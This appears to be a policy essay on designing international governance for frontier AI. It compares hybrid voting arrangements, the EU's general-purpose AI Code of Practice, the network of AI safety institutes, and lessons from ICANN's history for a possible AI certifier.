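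The IAIGO would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as an autonomous AI escaping control or terrorists misusing a frontier model. Its founding charter would leave out privacy, bias and human rights, because Bayer expects states with opposed political systems to agree on little besides survival. Groups of countries could add stricter agreements of their own. A rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours in an emergency.

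Bayer argues that the largest technology companies already have a kind of sovereignty, because they own infrastructure that states depend on, and that they lobby governments heavily. Giving them a formal seat in the organisation that oversees them would bring some of that lobbying into the open. They could still lobby ministers in private, which weakens this argument. Companies can also agree on technical standards when their governments are hostile to each other.

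Bayer promises the four groups equal representation but doesn't specify the number of seats or the voting rule. Equal representation could mean a quarter of the votes for each group or one vote for each member, and these could produce opposite results. States could veto "foundational standards" but not technical enforcement. It is unclear whether one state could veto alone or a majority would have to agree.

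The boundary between the two kinds of decision matters just as much. Suppose the IAIGO wanted every developer to give outside evaluators access to a model before release. States could veto this rule if it were classified as a foundational standard, but not if it were classified as a way of enforcing a general duty to reduce risk before release. Whoever classifies the proposal could therefore decide whether it is adopted, and a government about to lose the vote would insist that the rule was foundational.

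Bayer recognises that powerful states or companies might capture the organisation, and recommends rotating seats, open nominations for working groups, public comment and rights of appeal. Bayer also would not let companies define risk categories by themselves. These protections are sensible, but without a voting rule nobody can work out how many companies or states it would take to block a decision.

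### Others draft, states decide

The European Union has used the second arrangement. Its AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models. It also requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, to encourage and facilitate a code of practice on how to meet those duties.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission. They came from model developers, companies that build on their models, other industry, civil society and universities. Representatives of EU member states and observers from Europe and elsewhere also took part in the process.

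The participants commented on the drafts, but the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote them, as the European Commission explained when it published the first one. The AI Office appointed these independent experts, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists expertise, experience, independence, and a balance of regions and genders among the grounds for choosing them.

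Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. These followed Chatham House rules, under which attendees may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The European Commission said the AI Office had promised everyone else high-level minutes. Other participants could therefore learn roughly what the developers wanted, but probably not which company had asked for a particular change.

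The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, set out broad principles and left much of the detail open. The European Commission says the chairs took questions on it in working groups, polled participants and received 354 written submissions. The second draft, in December, filled in many of the measures. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited another round of written comments by 30 March. It had a simpler structure, with 16 commitments for developers of the most capable models, compared with ten in the final version.

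One change that mattered particularly for human rights concerned large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft required developers of the most capable models to assess this risk, while the third only listed it among risks they might consider. The final text again requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they identify risks, but names only four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

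*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that industry participation significantly shaped the Code and that developers keep considerable discretion in interpreting their duties. This is plausible given the private workshops, but we can't tell from the drafts whose arguments persuaded the chairs. It would have been easier to tell if the chairs had been required to publish each major objection and their answer to it.

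The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months later than planned and three weeks before the legal duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.

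The participants advised, the experts wrote the Code and public authorities made the decisions. Strictly speaking, this makes the Code a weak hybrid, because companies could decide only whether to sign.

### What a signature on the Code does

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

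A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the European Commission focuses on checking whether the signatory follows the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for that chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show compliance in another way, such as by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

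Meta therefore still has to comply with the law, even though it did not sign the Code. Under the White House accord, by contrast, a company that stayed out would have no corresponding duties. But signing the Code is only a promise to follow it, and the Commission does not issue a certificate when a company keeps that promise. OpenAI's name on the list of signatories doesn't mean that an assessor has checked its latest model.

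Signatories can also leave at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but signatories commit to an updated version only if they sign again. Developers could use this to resist a stricter version, although the Commission could still enforce the law's underlying duties against them.

Parts of the Code need a good deal of interpretation. For example, it requires developers to divide responsibility for risk among people who oversee it, own it, support and monitor its management, and provide assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how to interpret that one commitment and adds a checklist. Whoever writes such guidance has some of the power that the drafting process seemed to give to the chairs. Here the writer is a public authority, but signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by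 the AI Office, on applying the Code consistently.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model if the information is inadequate, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the maximum fine is far higher than in Illinois.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety, security and independent outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed enough summaries of their training data or joined informal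 talks about compliance. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests show that the Commission is willing to use its new powers, but they do not yet show that it will fine a leading developer.

The Code works because Europe had a law, a regulator and a valuable market before drafting began. An international body would start with none of these. It could copy the drafting process quite easily, but it would still need states to give the text legal force.

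### Separate organisations that recognise one another

National AI safety institutes might avoid the need for one vote. They belong to governments but employ technical experts, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that they work through several groups of countries at once.

Allied countries would write safety thresholds and test methods. The United States and China, possibly with the same allies, would work on standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. ISO and IEC would handle subjects that need wide participation, such as terminology. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares how quickly the three groups could respond, how legitimate their standards would be and how much expertise they would have.

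| | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied countries | High | Low | High |
| United States and China, possibly with allies | Medium | Medium | High |
| ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low |

These are a policy brief's judgements, not measurements, but the trade-off is believable. Recognition could let one group make up for another's weakness, much as Roberts and Ziosi would divide work between ISO and quicker organisations. For example, a national regulator could accept results from any laboratory that followed an ISO standard based on the allied institutes' test methods. Each organisation would still decide under its own rules.

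Companies would take part mainly through ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Those bodies collect views from industry and often know less about AI than the companies do. The institutes could give the standards bodies public-interest advice, which would reduce the risk of capture by the companies. In most countries, though, the institute would need more staff and a wider mandate before it could also write standards.

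The institutes already have a network, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes their institutes and offices as "technical organisations". In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

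The network met in Seoul in July 2026 with companies and civil society groups and completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance helps outside evaluators define what they are testing, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable and make a proper effort to elicit a model's abilities. These details are essential if regulators are to accept one another's results.

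This took the network about 20 months, which is no faster than a quick ISO standard. The institutes did other work in that time, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a small group of allies would always respond quickly.

Recognition can also fail when it is needed. Britain and the United States both belonged to the network in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI. Nothing in the network prevented this, because members share methods but have no duty to accept one another's tests or grant access to models. China isn't a member. A certifier built from separate organisations would need a written agreement on whose results count, what happens after a disagreement and how long a member has to decide.

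### Ways to divide votes

Any organisation with a joint vote has to decide how much each member's vote counts. The International Monetary Fund uses weighted votes and bases most of them on countries' financial contributions. Its biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16%, can block them alone. An AI body could base votes on how much computing power or how many frontier developers each state hosts, which could give the leading states a similar veto.

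A reserved seat guarantees a member a place on the board, but the voting rule determines how much that member can block. A state with one reserved seat on a board of 30 has little power to block decisions under a simple majority, but can block any decision under unanimity. Consensus usually means that a decision passes if nobody present formally objects. This encourages members to find wording that everybody can accept, but a determined opponent can often get a proposed rule weakened by waiting.

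Requiring a majority in every group protects each group from the others, as it would in forest certification if every chamber had to agree. The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, does something similar with two blocs. One is made up of donor governments, a foundation and private companies, and the other of countries that carry out the programmes, non-governmental organisations and affected communities. If the board can't reach consensus, a motion needs two-thirds of each bloc. Companies have a vote, but they can't block a motion unless enough donors agree with them.

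### One rule under several voting systems

A hypothetical body has 30 states, six developers and 12 civil-society groups as members. It votes on a rule requiring every developer to give outside evaluators access to a frontier model before release. The rule needs a two-thirds majority to pass. Twenty-four states, one developer and 11 civil-society groups vote in favour. Everyone else votes against, including the two states that host all six developers.

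| Who votes, and with what weight | Sum | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States only | 24 ÷ 30 | 80% | Passes |
| Three groups, one-third each | (80 + 16.67 + 91.67) ÷ 3 | 62.8% | Fails |
| States half, other groups one-quarter each | 40 + 4.17 + 22.92 | 67.1% | Passes |
| States and civil society, half each; developers advise | (80 + 91.67) ÷ 2 | 85.8% | Passes |

Even with 80% of states in favor, the rule binds no developer if the two host states refuse to put it into their law. The 24 supporting states could still refuse to buy products from developers that deny access, but those states may not make up a large market. This system also gives no binding say to the people who know the models best or to those who might speak for the public.

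With three equal groups, the rule fails by about four percentage points. Each developer has one-sixth of its group's third, or 5.6% of the total, which is about as much as five states with 1.1% each. If a second developer had voted yes, the rule would have passed with 68.3%. If both host states had changed sides instead, it would still have failed, with 65%. The system gives developers a reason to cooperate with the body, but the public would struggle to accept that a single company had more voting power than the two governments responsible for regulating it.

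The rule narrowly passes under the ILO's proportions, which give governments half the weight, but the lone developer still decides the result. Without its vote, support would drop to 62.9%. The host states would presumably put considerable pressure on that company to change its vote.

When developers only advise, the rule passes easily, but the other members may ignore a good technical objection because they do not need any developer's vote. For example, if the rule required developers to send evaluators a complete copy of the model, the developers might correctly warn that this would make theft much easier and that supervised access on their own premises would be enough. The body should have to answer such objections in writing before it votes. The Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) recommends that companies send members of their model development teams to these discussions instead of relying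 on policy or diplomatic representatives. This would also make it easier to tell a real security problem from a commercial complaint.

Other voting systems would block the rule. If it needed a majority in each group, it would fail because only one developer in six supports it. If it needed consensus, any objector could block it. Giving powerful states extra votes could also block it. If each of the two host states had ten votes and the other 28 states had one each, support among states would fall to 24 of 48 votes, or 50%.

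None of these voting systems is neutral, so founding members would probably work out how likely decisions would go under each one before accepting it. A proposal for "equal representation" that doesn't show how the votes would add up leaves out what they would argue about most.

### The people who prepare the decision

Members vote on text that somebody has prepared. In the hypothetical vote, the staff might have defined "access" as a few weeks of sending questions to the model, or as full inspection of its parameters. That choice could matter more than a few votes either way. This is one reason to want a secretariat (the permanent staff) that doesn't take orders from individual members.

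Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, tested this idea on 53 international organisations in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017). Organisations performed better when their staff could in practice set agendas and develop policy without interference from states. Independence written into their rules was a poor guide to performance. Staff were more likely to be independent in practice when they had working alliances with outside groups and did work that states found hard to monitor.

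This supports giving civil society and researchers a regular role, because they can make it politically damaging for a government to interfere with the staff. It does not show that independence alone caused the better performance. Lall also relied mainly on assessments by donor governments, which judge matters such as whether an organisation delivers aid effectively. Refusing to certify a powerful country's most valuable company would put a secretariat under more pressure than most of the work those governments assessed.

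An alliance with developers may free the staff from governments but make them dependent on companies if they need developers for information, computing power or their next jobs. A fixed budget from a compulsory levy, long non-renewable terms for senior staff and the right to publish findings without a vote would protect their independence better than a statement in the charter.

### What shared power gains and costs

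Supporters of hybrid bodies hope to combine the legitimacy of states and civil society with the expertise of companies and researchers. The National University of Singapore's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues that companies should take part without owning the process and that civil society should join before decisions are made. It also argues against asking scientists to settle political questions alone. If a group has a vote, the other members at least have to take it seriously, which they may not do if it is only invited to comment.

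But each group with a veto makes a decision less likely. If three groups would each independently approve a sensible rule 80% of the time, all three would approve it only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Vetoes also stop bad rules. If each group had a 40% chance of approving a bad rule, all three would approve it only about 6% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real groups influence one another, but they show why a body can avoid most mistakes and still accomplish little.

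When a hybrid body is slow to agree on rules for frontier AI, the delay helps some members more than others. If the body can't agree on access for evaluators, for example, developers can release their models under the existing rules. A veto is therefore more useful to developers than to civil society, because one veto is enough to block a new rule, while adopting one requires everybody's agreement.

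The ILO, a long-established hybrid, got stuck in this way in 2012. A committee of its conference examines countries that appear to have broken conventions. That year, employers and workers could not agree on the list of cases, largely because they disagreed about whether an ILO convention protected the right to strike, so the committee examined none. It resumed its work the following year, but a year's gap would be much more serious for a body that decided whether new models were safe to release.

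Shared decisions can also make it hard to say who is responsible. Suppose the invented body narrows its access rule to win a second developer's vote, and an evaluator then misses a danger it would have found under the original rule. States can blame the developers for demanding the change, developers can point out that most states voted for it, and civil society can say that it accepted the compromise reluctantly. Published votes and reasons would show who did what, but not who had to fix the problem.

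Responsibility is clearer in the European arrangement. The experts wrote the Code and companies chose whether to sign, but the Commission has the legal duty to supervise developers, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The AI Act also limited the damage a deadlock could do. If the Code had not been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have set common rules itself. Developers who delayed the drafting therefore risked getting rules they had less chance to influence.

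## What internet governance shows

Trager and colleagues list ICANN, the private non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, among the legal forms their International AI Organization could take. ICANN writes rules for companies worldwide without a treaty, approves the firms that sell domain names, and can withdraw its approval. It has done this since soon after its founding in 1998, so its record is long enough to show its weaknesses.

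### Names, numbers and protocols

Every network on the internet needs numerical addresses, and most websites also have a memorable name. When someone types a name into a browser, the domain name system looks up the matching number. The search starts from a short master list called the root zone, which shows who runs each ending, such as .com, .org or .ru. Names and numbers have to be unique, because if two companies held the same name, a message meant for one could reach the other.

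Computers also need common protocols, the technical rules for packaging and exchanging data. Any number of people can use the same protocol at once, so nobody has to hand out protocols or decide who owns them.

| Body | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Coordinates the root zone, sets policy for general endings such as .com, and allocates blocks of numbers to the regional registries | A board with no government officials on it |
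| Five regional address registries | Distribute numbers to networks in their part of the world | Mostly the network operators that belong to them |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Writes many of the internet's main protocols | Anyone who takes part, by rough consensus |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and sets telecommunications standards | States |
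| Internet Governance Forum | Holds a yearly UN discussion of internet policy | Nobody, because it makes no binding decisions |

The Internet Engineering Task Force has no headquarters and no formal members. According to Mueller and Yoo, its participants work mainly through mailing lists and at three meetings a year, all open to anyone.

ICANN's nearest equivalent to a certificate is its contract with registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public. ICANN calls this accreditation, although that term usually refers to approving assessors, and registrars don't assess anyone. In 2007, it ended the accreditation of RegisterFly, whose customers had been losing their names, and had the names transferred to another company. CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root* criticises reliance on such contracts because they leave something the whole internet depends on outside public international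 law.

### How ICANN acquired its authority

For years the computer scientist Jon Postel kept the internet's lists of names and numbers under US government research contracts. This informal arrangement came under strain in the 1990s, when businesses moved online and domain names became valuable. In 1998 the US government created ICANN to replace it with an international system led by the private sector, according to a Georgia Tech article on a book by Milton Mueller (not the Mueller who wrote with Yoo). Mueller is a professor there and heads the Internet Governance Project, a policy research group.

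The Commerce Department signed an agreement with ICANN in November 1998 and later gave it a contract to manage the root zone. Officials expected to hand over control by the autumn of 2000, but the department kept the contract in place until 1 October 2016. Until then, the department had to authorise every change to the root zone and could have given the contract to another organisation.

A dispute over .xxx, a proposed domain ending for pornography sites, showed how the US government's contract with ICANN could give it influence that other governments lacked. ICANN had begun negotiating with the company that wanted to run .xxx when, in 2005, the Commerce Department asked for a delay after thousands of complaints from the American public. Other governments objected too, and ICANN's board rejected the application in 2007, though the American request may not have decided the matter. The company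 challenged the decision before an independent panel and won in 2010, and ICANN approved .xxx in 2011.

In 2009, ICANN and the US Department of Commerce signed a looser agreement, the Affirmation of Commitments. According to the text that Domain Mondo (2015) republished, ICANN promised transparent budgets and fact-based policy, and the department promised to keep taking part in ICANN's committee of governments. The Next Web's *Here's the plan for separating control of the internet* (2015) dates the end of the department's control to 2009, which is too early because the contract for the root zone ran until 2016.

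In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the US Commerce Department's oversight of ICANN harder to defend abroad. The department announced in March 2014 that it would give up this role, but said it would not accept any plan that replaced it with governments or an intergovernmental organisation. ICANN's participants produced a 199-page proposal. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the department's contract with ICANN lapsed.

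### What replaced the American contract

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023). A nominating committee picks eight of them. The regional address registries, the managers of country-code domains such as .ru, and the organisation for generic domains choose two each. Groups representing ordinary internet users choose one, and ICANN's president holds the last seat. No official of a national government or a treaty organisation may be a director.

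Governments have an advisory committee instead. If no member government formally objects to the committee's advice, the board needs 60% of its votes, or ten of the 16 directors, to reject it. If it does reject the advice, the board must look for a solution that both sides can accept. Governments therefore have more influence than the word "advisory" suggests, but only when they agree with one another.

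The American government's power to take the contract away passed, in a weaker form, to the Empowered Community. Its five members are the address registries, the managers of country-code domains, the organisation for generic domains, the users' committee and the governments' committee. Together they can remove directors, reject budgets, block changes to the bylaws and take ICANN to court. Every director except the president signs a conditional resignation letter before taking office, so a director whom the community removes can't contest the decision.

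ICANN also has a rule to stop governments from using both routes at once. If the board adopts a policy because the governments' committee advised it to, and the other groups want to challenge that policy, the governments cannot vote on the challenge in the Empowered Community. A step that would normally need support from four of the five groups then needs only three, with no more than one objecting. A hybrid AI body could use a similar rule to stop developers from writing a standard as advisers and then defending it as voters.

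In July 2026, the community used its powers to approve changes to the rules for overseeing how ICANN runs the root. Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) lists four groups as approving and omits the governments' committee without explaining why. The address registries supported the changes after finding that they would not affect the registries' own work, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026). The procedure works for routine matters, but this vote did little to test whether the community could stop a determined board.

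### Independent review

Anyone materially harmed by an ICANN decision can ask an independent panel to decide whether the decision broke ICANN's bylaws. ICANN and the complainant each choose one panellist, and those two choose the third. All three normally come from a standing list of legal experts. The panel works from published documents and should decide within six months. ICANN pays the administrative costs, but each side normally pays its own lawyers.

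The panel that decided the .xxx case considered its findings advisory. Under its current bylaws, ICANN agrees to treat a panel's decision as binding, and the winner can go to court if the board ignores it. These terms are much stronger than anything in the White House accord or the published plans for SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing.

ICANN's process for reviewing its decisions is slow. In June 2019, ICANN removed the price limits on .org names, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 people and organisations that commented were opposed. Namecheap, a large registrar, asked for a review in February 2020. In December 2022, the review panel decided that ICANN had broken its bylaws, mainly because the board had not made the decision openly, but the panel did not restore the limits. A developer that waited almost three years to learn whether a certifier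 had wrongly failed its model would have released several newer models by then.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) takes a more favourable view of ICANN's accountability. It applies the principles of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries without privatising them or handing them to the state. ICANN fits several of these principles: defined groups with specific roles, rules made by the people they affect, regular independent reviews, and penalties that escalate from community pressure to the removal of directors.

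ICANN has not held its reviews as regularly as this account suggests. In February 2026, ICANN (2026) proposed temporarily suspending the duty to start some of them, in response to community concerns that it was already out of compliance with its own bylaws. There may be good reasons to redesign the reviews, but missing a compulsory review and then proposing to suspend the requirement weakens the case for self-imposed accountability. An AI certifier would do better to let an outside body start its reviews.

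### Dubai, 2012: states against the multistakeholder model

In December 2012 the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia and several allies, including China and Saudi Arabia for a time, proposed giving states equal rights to manage the internet, including the allocation of names and numbers. The proposal would have moved ICANN's central task into an organisation where only states vote. Its sponsors withdrew it during the conference.

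The dispute continued over a nonbinding resolution, attached to the treaty, that said all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance. In the early hours, the chairman asked for a show of support and then declared the resolution adopted, which annoyed delegations that had not understood they were voting. Some governments also objected to new treaty articles on network security and unwanted email because they feared the articles would be used to justify censorship.

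Of the 144 states entitled to sign the treaty, 89 signed in Dubai. The United States, Britain, most of the European Union, Japan and India did not. ICANN carried on as before, because the treaty gave the ITU no power over the root zone and ICANN's contract was still with the American government.

At the 2012 Dubai conference, 62% of the eligible states signed a text that many Western governments thought went too far. Defenders of ICANN remember the conference as a victory for the multistakeholder model, but most states had taken the other side. Their text did not change who ran the internet's naming system, and the United States, which controlled the root, had not signed it. A state-run AI certifier that the United States or China opposed would have the same problem, even if most states supported it.

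### The .org sale: who checks a private body?

The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, owned the registry that runs .org, the ending of more than ten million domain names, including those of many charities and campaign groups. In November 2019 it agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The announcement came less than five months after ICANN removed the limits on .org prices, and customers feared that a commercial owner would raise prices or give in more easily to demands for censorship.

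The registry's contract with ICANN required it to get ICANN's approval for a change of control. Protests by non-profits kept the sale in the news for months, but the board had still not decided when California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to it on 15 April 2020 urging it to refuse. He had legal authority over ICANN because it is a Californian non-profit. The board withheld its consent on 30 April. Its reasons included the change from a public-interest owner to one that would answer to investors, and the $360 million of debt the registry would have taken on.

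The outcome has two plausible explanations. ICANN's open procedures may have worked, because public comments and demands for information gave the board good reasons to refuse. Or a public official may have stopped a private body from making a serious mistake. The second explanation probably matters more, because the board had ignored a great many public comments on prices ten months earlier. This is relevant to SAFA's planners because even a certifier with no government role needs somebody outside it who can make it reconsider.

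Californian supervision also has a drawback. An official elected by Californians helped decide the fate of a registry with customers around the world. Most of those customers seem to have wanted the same outcome as the official, but if they had not, they would have had no equivalent official to approach.

### Russian domains, 2022: neutrality under pressure

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian top-level domains and to shut down root servers in Russia, arguing that this would limit Russian propaganda. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He said that ICANN's policies did not allow it to disconnect a country on its own initiative, that it had no power to impose sanctions, and that acting on one government's demand would damage trust in the whole system.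 The IP address registry for Europe and the Middle East refused a similar request to withdraw Russian addresses.

ICANN's bylaws made it much easier to refuse Ukraine's request. They bar ICANN from acting outside its mission, regulating the content that internet services carry, or singling out a party for unfair treatment. Many directors probably sympathised with Ukraine, but they could say that the decision was not ICANN's to make. The refusal also kept independent websites within reach of ordinary Russians. Russia had passed a law in 2019 to prepare a national naming system, so cutting the country off might have split the internet without silencing the Russian state.

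Ukraine could reasonably answer that keeping an aggressor's government websites online was not neutral. It also had little means of appeal, because ICANN's internal reconsideration process and its independent review both exclude claims about the assignment of country-code domains.

An AI certifier could copy only part of ICANN's neutrality. If a developer's government starts a war, the certifier should not withdraw the developer's certificate unless the war has changed how the developer tests or secures its models. But the certifier's job is to judge what companies do. ICANN can usually defend a decision by showing that it followed a procedure, whereas a certifier also has to be right about whether a model is dangerous.

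### The UN's twenty-year review

At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, states disagreed about American control of ICANN. One result was the Internet Governance Forum, which lets everyone discuss internet policy but makes no decisions. The General Assembly had to renew the forum's mandate periodically, most recently for ten years in 2015.

On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs will continue to host its secretariat. The resolution did not settle how to fund the forum sustainably, and asked the secretary-general for a proposal. By then, more than 170 national, regional and youth forums had formed around the annual meeting.

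The Assembly agreed that internet governance must continue to be "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It added that governments, companies, civil society and technical experts should take part according to their "respective roles and responsibilities". That phrase does not define those roles, so a government can read it as reserving public policy for states. The Assembly also asked the forum to work on a dialogue among governments, with the participation of all the other groups.

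Member states adopted the text by consensus, although Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* describes tension between supporters of the multistakeholder model and defenders of state sovereignty. They will hold the next high-level review in 2035. RCC, a communications organisation of mostly post-Soviet states, says the text favours consolidating a "multilateral" approach, which usually means one led by governments. That reading is generous, because the document calls internet governance multistakeholder, but the planned dialogue among governments gives it some support.

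States alone decided that non-state groups would keep their place in the discussion. The forum's lack of power helps explain why nobody blocked its permanent status. The same governments would have argued much harder over a permanent body that could refuse a certificate.

The Assembly dealt with AI separately. It welcomed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which involves governments and other groups, and noted the work to set up a scientific panel. It did not give the Internet Governance Forum or ICANN responsibility for AI models.

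### Narrow mandates are easier to defend

ICANN's bylaws now give it a narrow mandate. They are very specific about its mission and core values, which they did not mention before 2002, according to ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws*. ICANN also may not run a registry or registrar that competes with the companies its policies affect. A similar rule for SAFA would settle whether an organisation that supervises outside testers should also do testing itself, which its planners were still debating in September.

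ICANN's narrow mandate gave it a principled reason to refuse Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's top-level domains, and gave states less reason to fight for control of the organisation. A similarly narrow mandate for an AI certifier might cover a developer's tests for cyber and biological weapons capabilities, but not political bias, copyright or employment. Bayer's plan for an organisation limited to catastrophic risks uses the same logic.

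Critics can point out that ICANN's mandate is less narrow in practice than on paper. ICANN has had to deal with the price of .org names and who owns the .org registry, which are hardly technical questions. Under its bylaws, contracts in force on 1 October 2016, and later ones on similar terms, cannot be challenged for exceeding its mission. A narrow mandate can also fail to protect the people who most need protection. An AI certifier that looked only at catastrophic risks could approve a developer whose model discriminated against millions of people.

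### A founding government's control lasts for years

American officials expected to control ICANN for about two years but did so for 18. Each delay had a reason, such as doubts about ICANN's accountability or fear of what other governments would do. The Commerce Department also decided whether ICANN was ready for independence, so it could always find another reason to wait.

Supporters of the American role argue that it protected ICANN from hostile governments when the organisation was young. There is some evidence for this from the Dubai conference, since the ITU could not simply take over a system that the United States controlled. The American government also eventually gave up its contract, which powerful states rarely do. It still has some influence because ICANN is a Californian corporation that has to obey American sanctions law.

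An AI body that began under American, British or Chinese sponsorship would need a date when the sponsor's special control ends, and someone other than the sponsor to decide whether to extend that control. Even this might not be enough, because a government that hosts the leading developers can influence a certifier without any formal role, as the September dispute over AISI's access to new models showed.

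### Open participation does not equalise influence

Anyone can join the Internet Engineering Task Force's mailing lists, but large network companies such as Cisco and Huawei have an advantage because they pay staff to take part. Big firms have the same advantage in other standards bodies.

ICANN once planned to go further than open meetings. BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members* recounts that in 1998 ICANN considered a worldwide membership with elections. In 2000, roughly 34,000 people voted online for five directors. ICANN then abandoned direct elections, and today it has no legal members. The groups representing the world's internet users choose one director. Registries and registrars, the companies that sell domain names, also choose one. There are far fewer of these companies than internet users, and each has far more money at stake.

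The UN resolution recognizes that governments and other groups from many developing countries lack the money, technical capacity and connections to participate fully in digital policy. Travel grants and online meetings help, but they don't fund the months of work between meetings.

Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who serves on ICANN's nominating committee, defends the system in a comment on CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* He accepts that civil society's participation in ICANN is far from perfect, but says that civil society was at least included from the beginning, unlike in AI governance. The .org campaigners would probably agree, since they lost the argument about prices but had a public process through which to fight the sale. Unequal influence is better than none, as long as the certifier doesn't present an open meeting as proof that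 everyone consented.

### Adoption can do the work of law

Nobody has to use ICANN's root zone. An internet provider could point its customers to a different list, and alternatives have existed since the 1990s. Hardly any do, because customers want names that work everywhere. Similarly, a company that invents its own protocol can't exchange data with anybody who uses the common one.

The pressure to comply is much weaker in AI. A company that ignores the common naming system is hard to reach online, but a model answers questions just as well without certification. Customers, insurers or governments would have to penalize developers that go uncertified. Control over chips or model access might give a certifier more leverage, depending on how easily developers could find substitutes.

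The history also suggests that ICANN needed law as well as adoption. A government contract gave it control of the root list that everybody was already using, so it did not win its position in open competition with rival roots. Courts can also enforce ICANN's contracts with registries and registrars.

Widespread adoption can also give control to a single company. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips, which became so common that developers of advanced models could hardly do without it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later bypassed it for some functions. If SAFA's test methods became equally hard to avoid, its founders would gain a great deal of power that nobody had decided to give them.

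### An "ICANN for AI"?

Chris McElroy, who has taken part in several internet governance working groups, started a debate on this among internet specialists in early 2026. CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* contrasts internet governance, which grew out of technical coordination, with AI governance, which started with political and ethical summits. Engineers had a working naming system before anyone argued about who should control it, but states are discussing an AI certifier without having agreed on what it should measure.

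Mok replied that ICANN cannot be a model for AI. He thinks it succeeded because a research network was becoming commercial, the American government wanted to hand over its administration, and a group of respected engineers was ready to take it on. Domain names must also be unique, so people accept a single coordinator, and the sale of each name helps fund it. But Mok doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI", and most governments want a choice of AI systems, preferably including some of their own.

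Mok's point about money is particularly useful because ICANN's fees come from hundreds of millions of names, even if a few large companies collect much of the money. A levy on frontier developers would come from perhaps a dozen firms, and losing one could leave the certifier short of money. His point about uniqueness is a strong argument against a single AI regulator but a weaker one against a common certifier. Countries fly aircraft from competing manufacturers and still agree on minimum safety standards.

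CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* criticized Mok for omitting evidence from more than a dozen independent reviews of ICANN's decisions, which the article treats as a warning about capture. Mok replied that he had never proposed ICANN as a model and that he agreed with much of the criticism. The review record can support both sides. Complainants have shown that ICANN broke its own rules, but they could do so only because ICANN had written rules, published documents and agreed to outside panels. AI developers' voluntary commitments rarely give outsiders anything similar.

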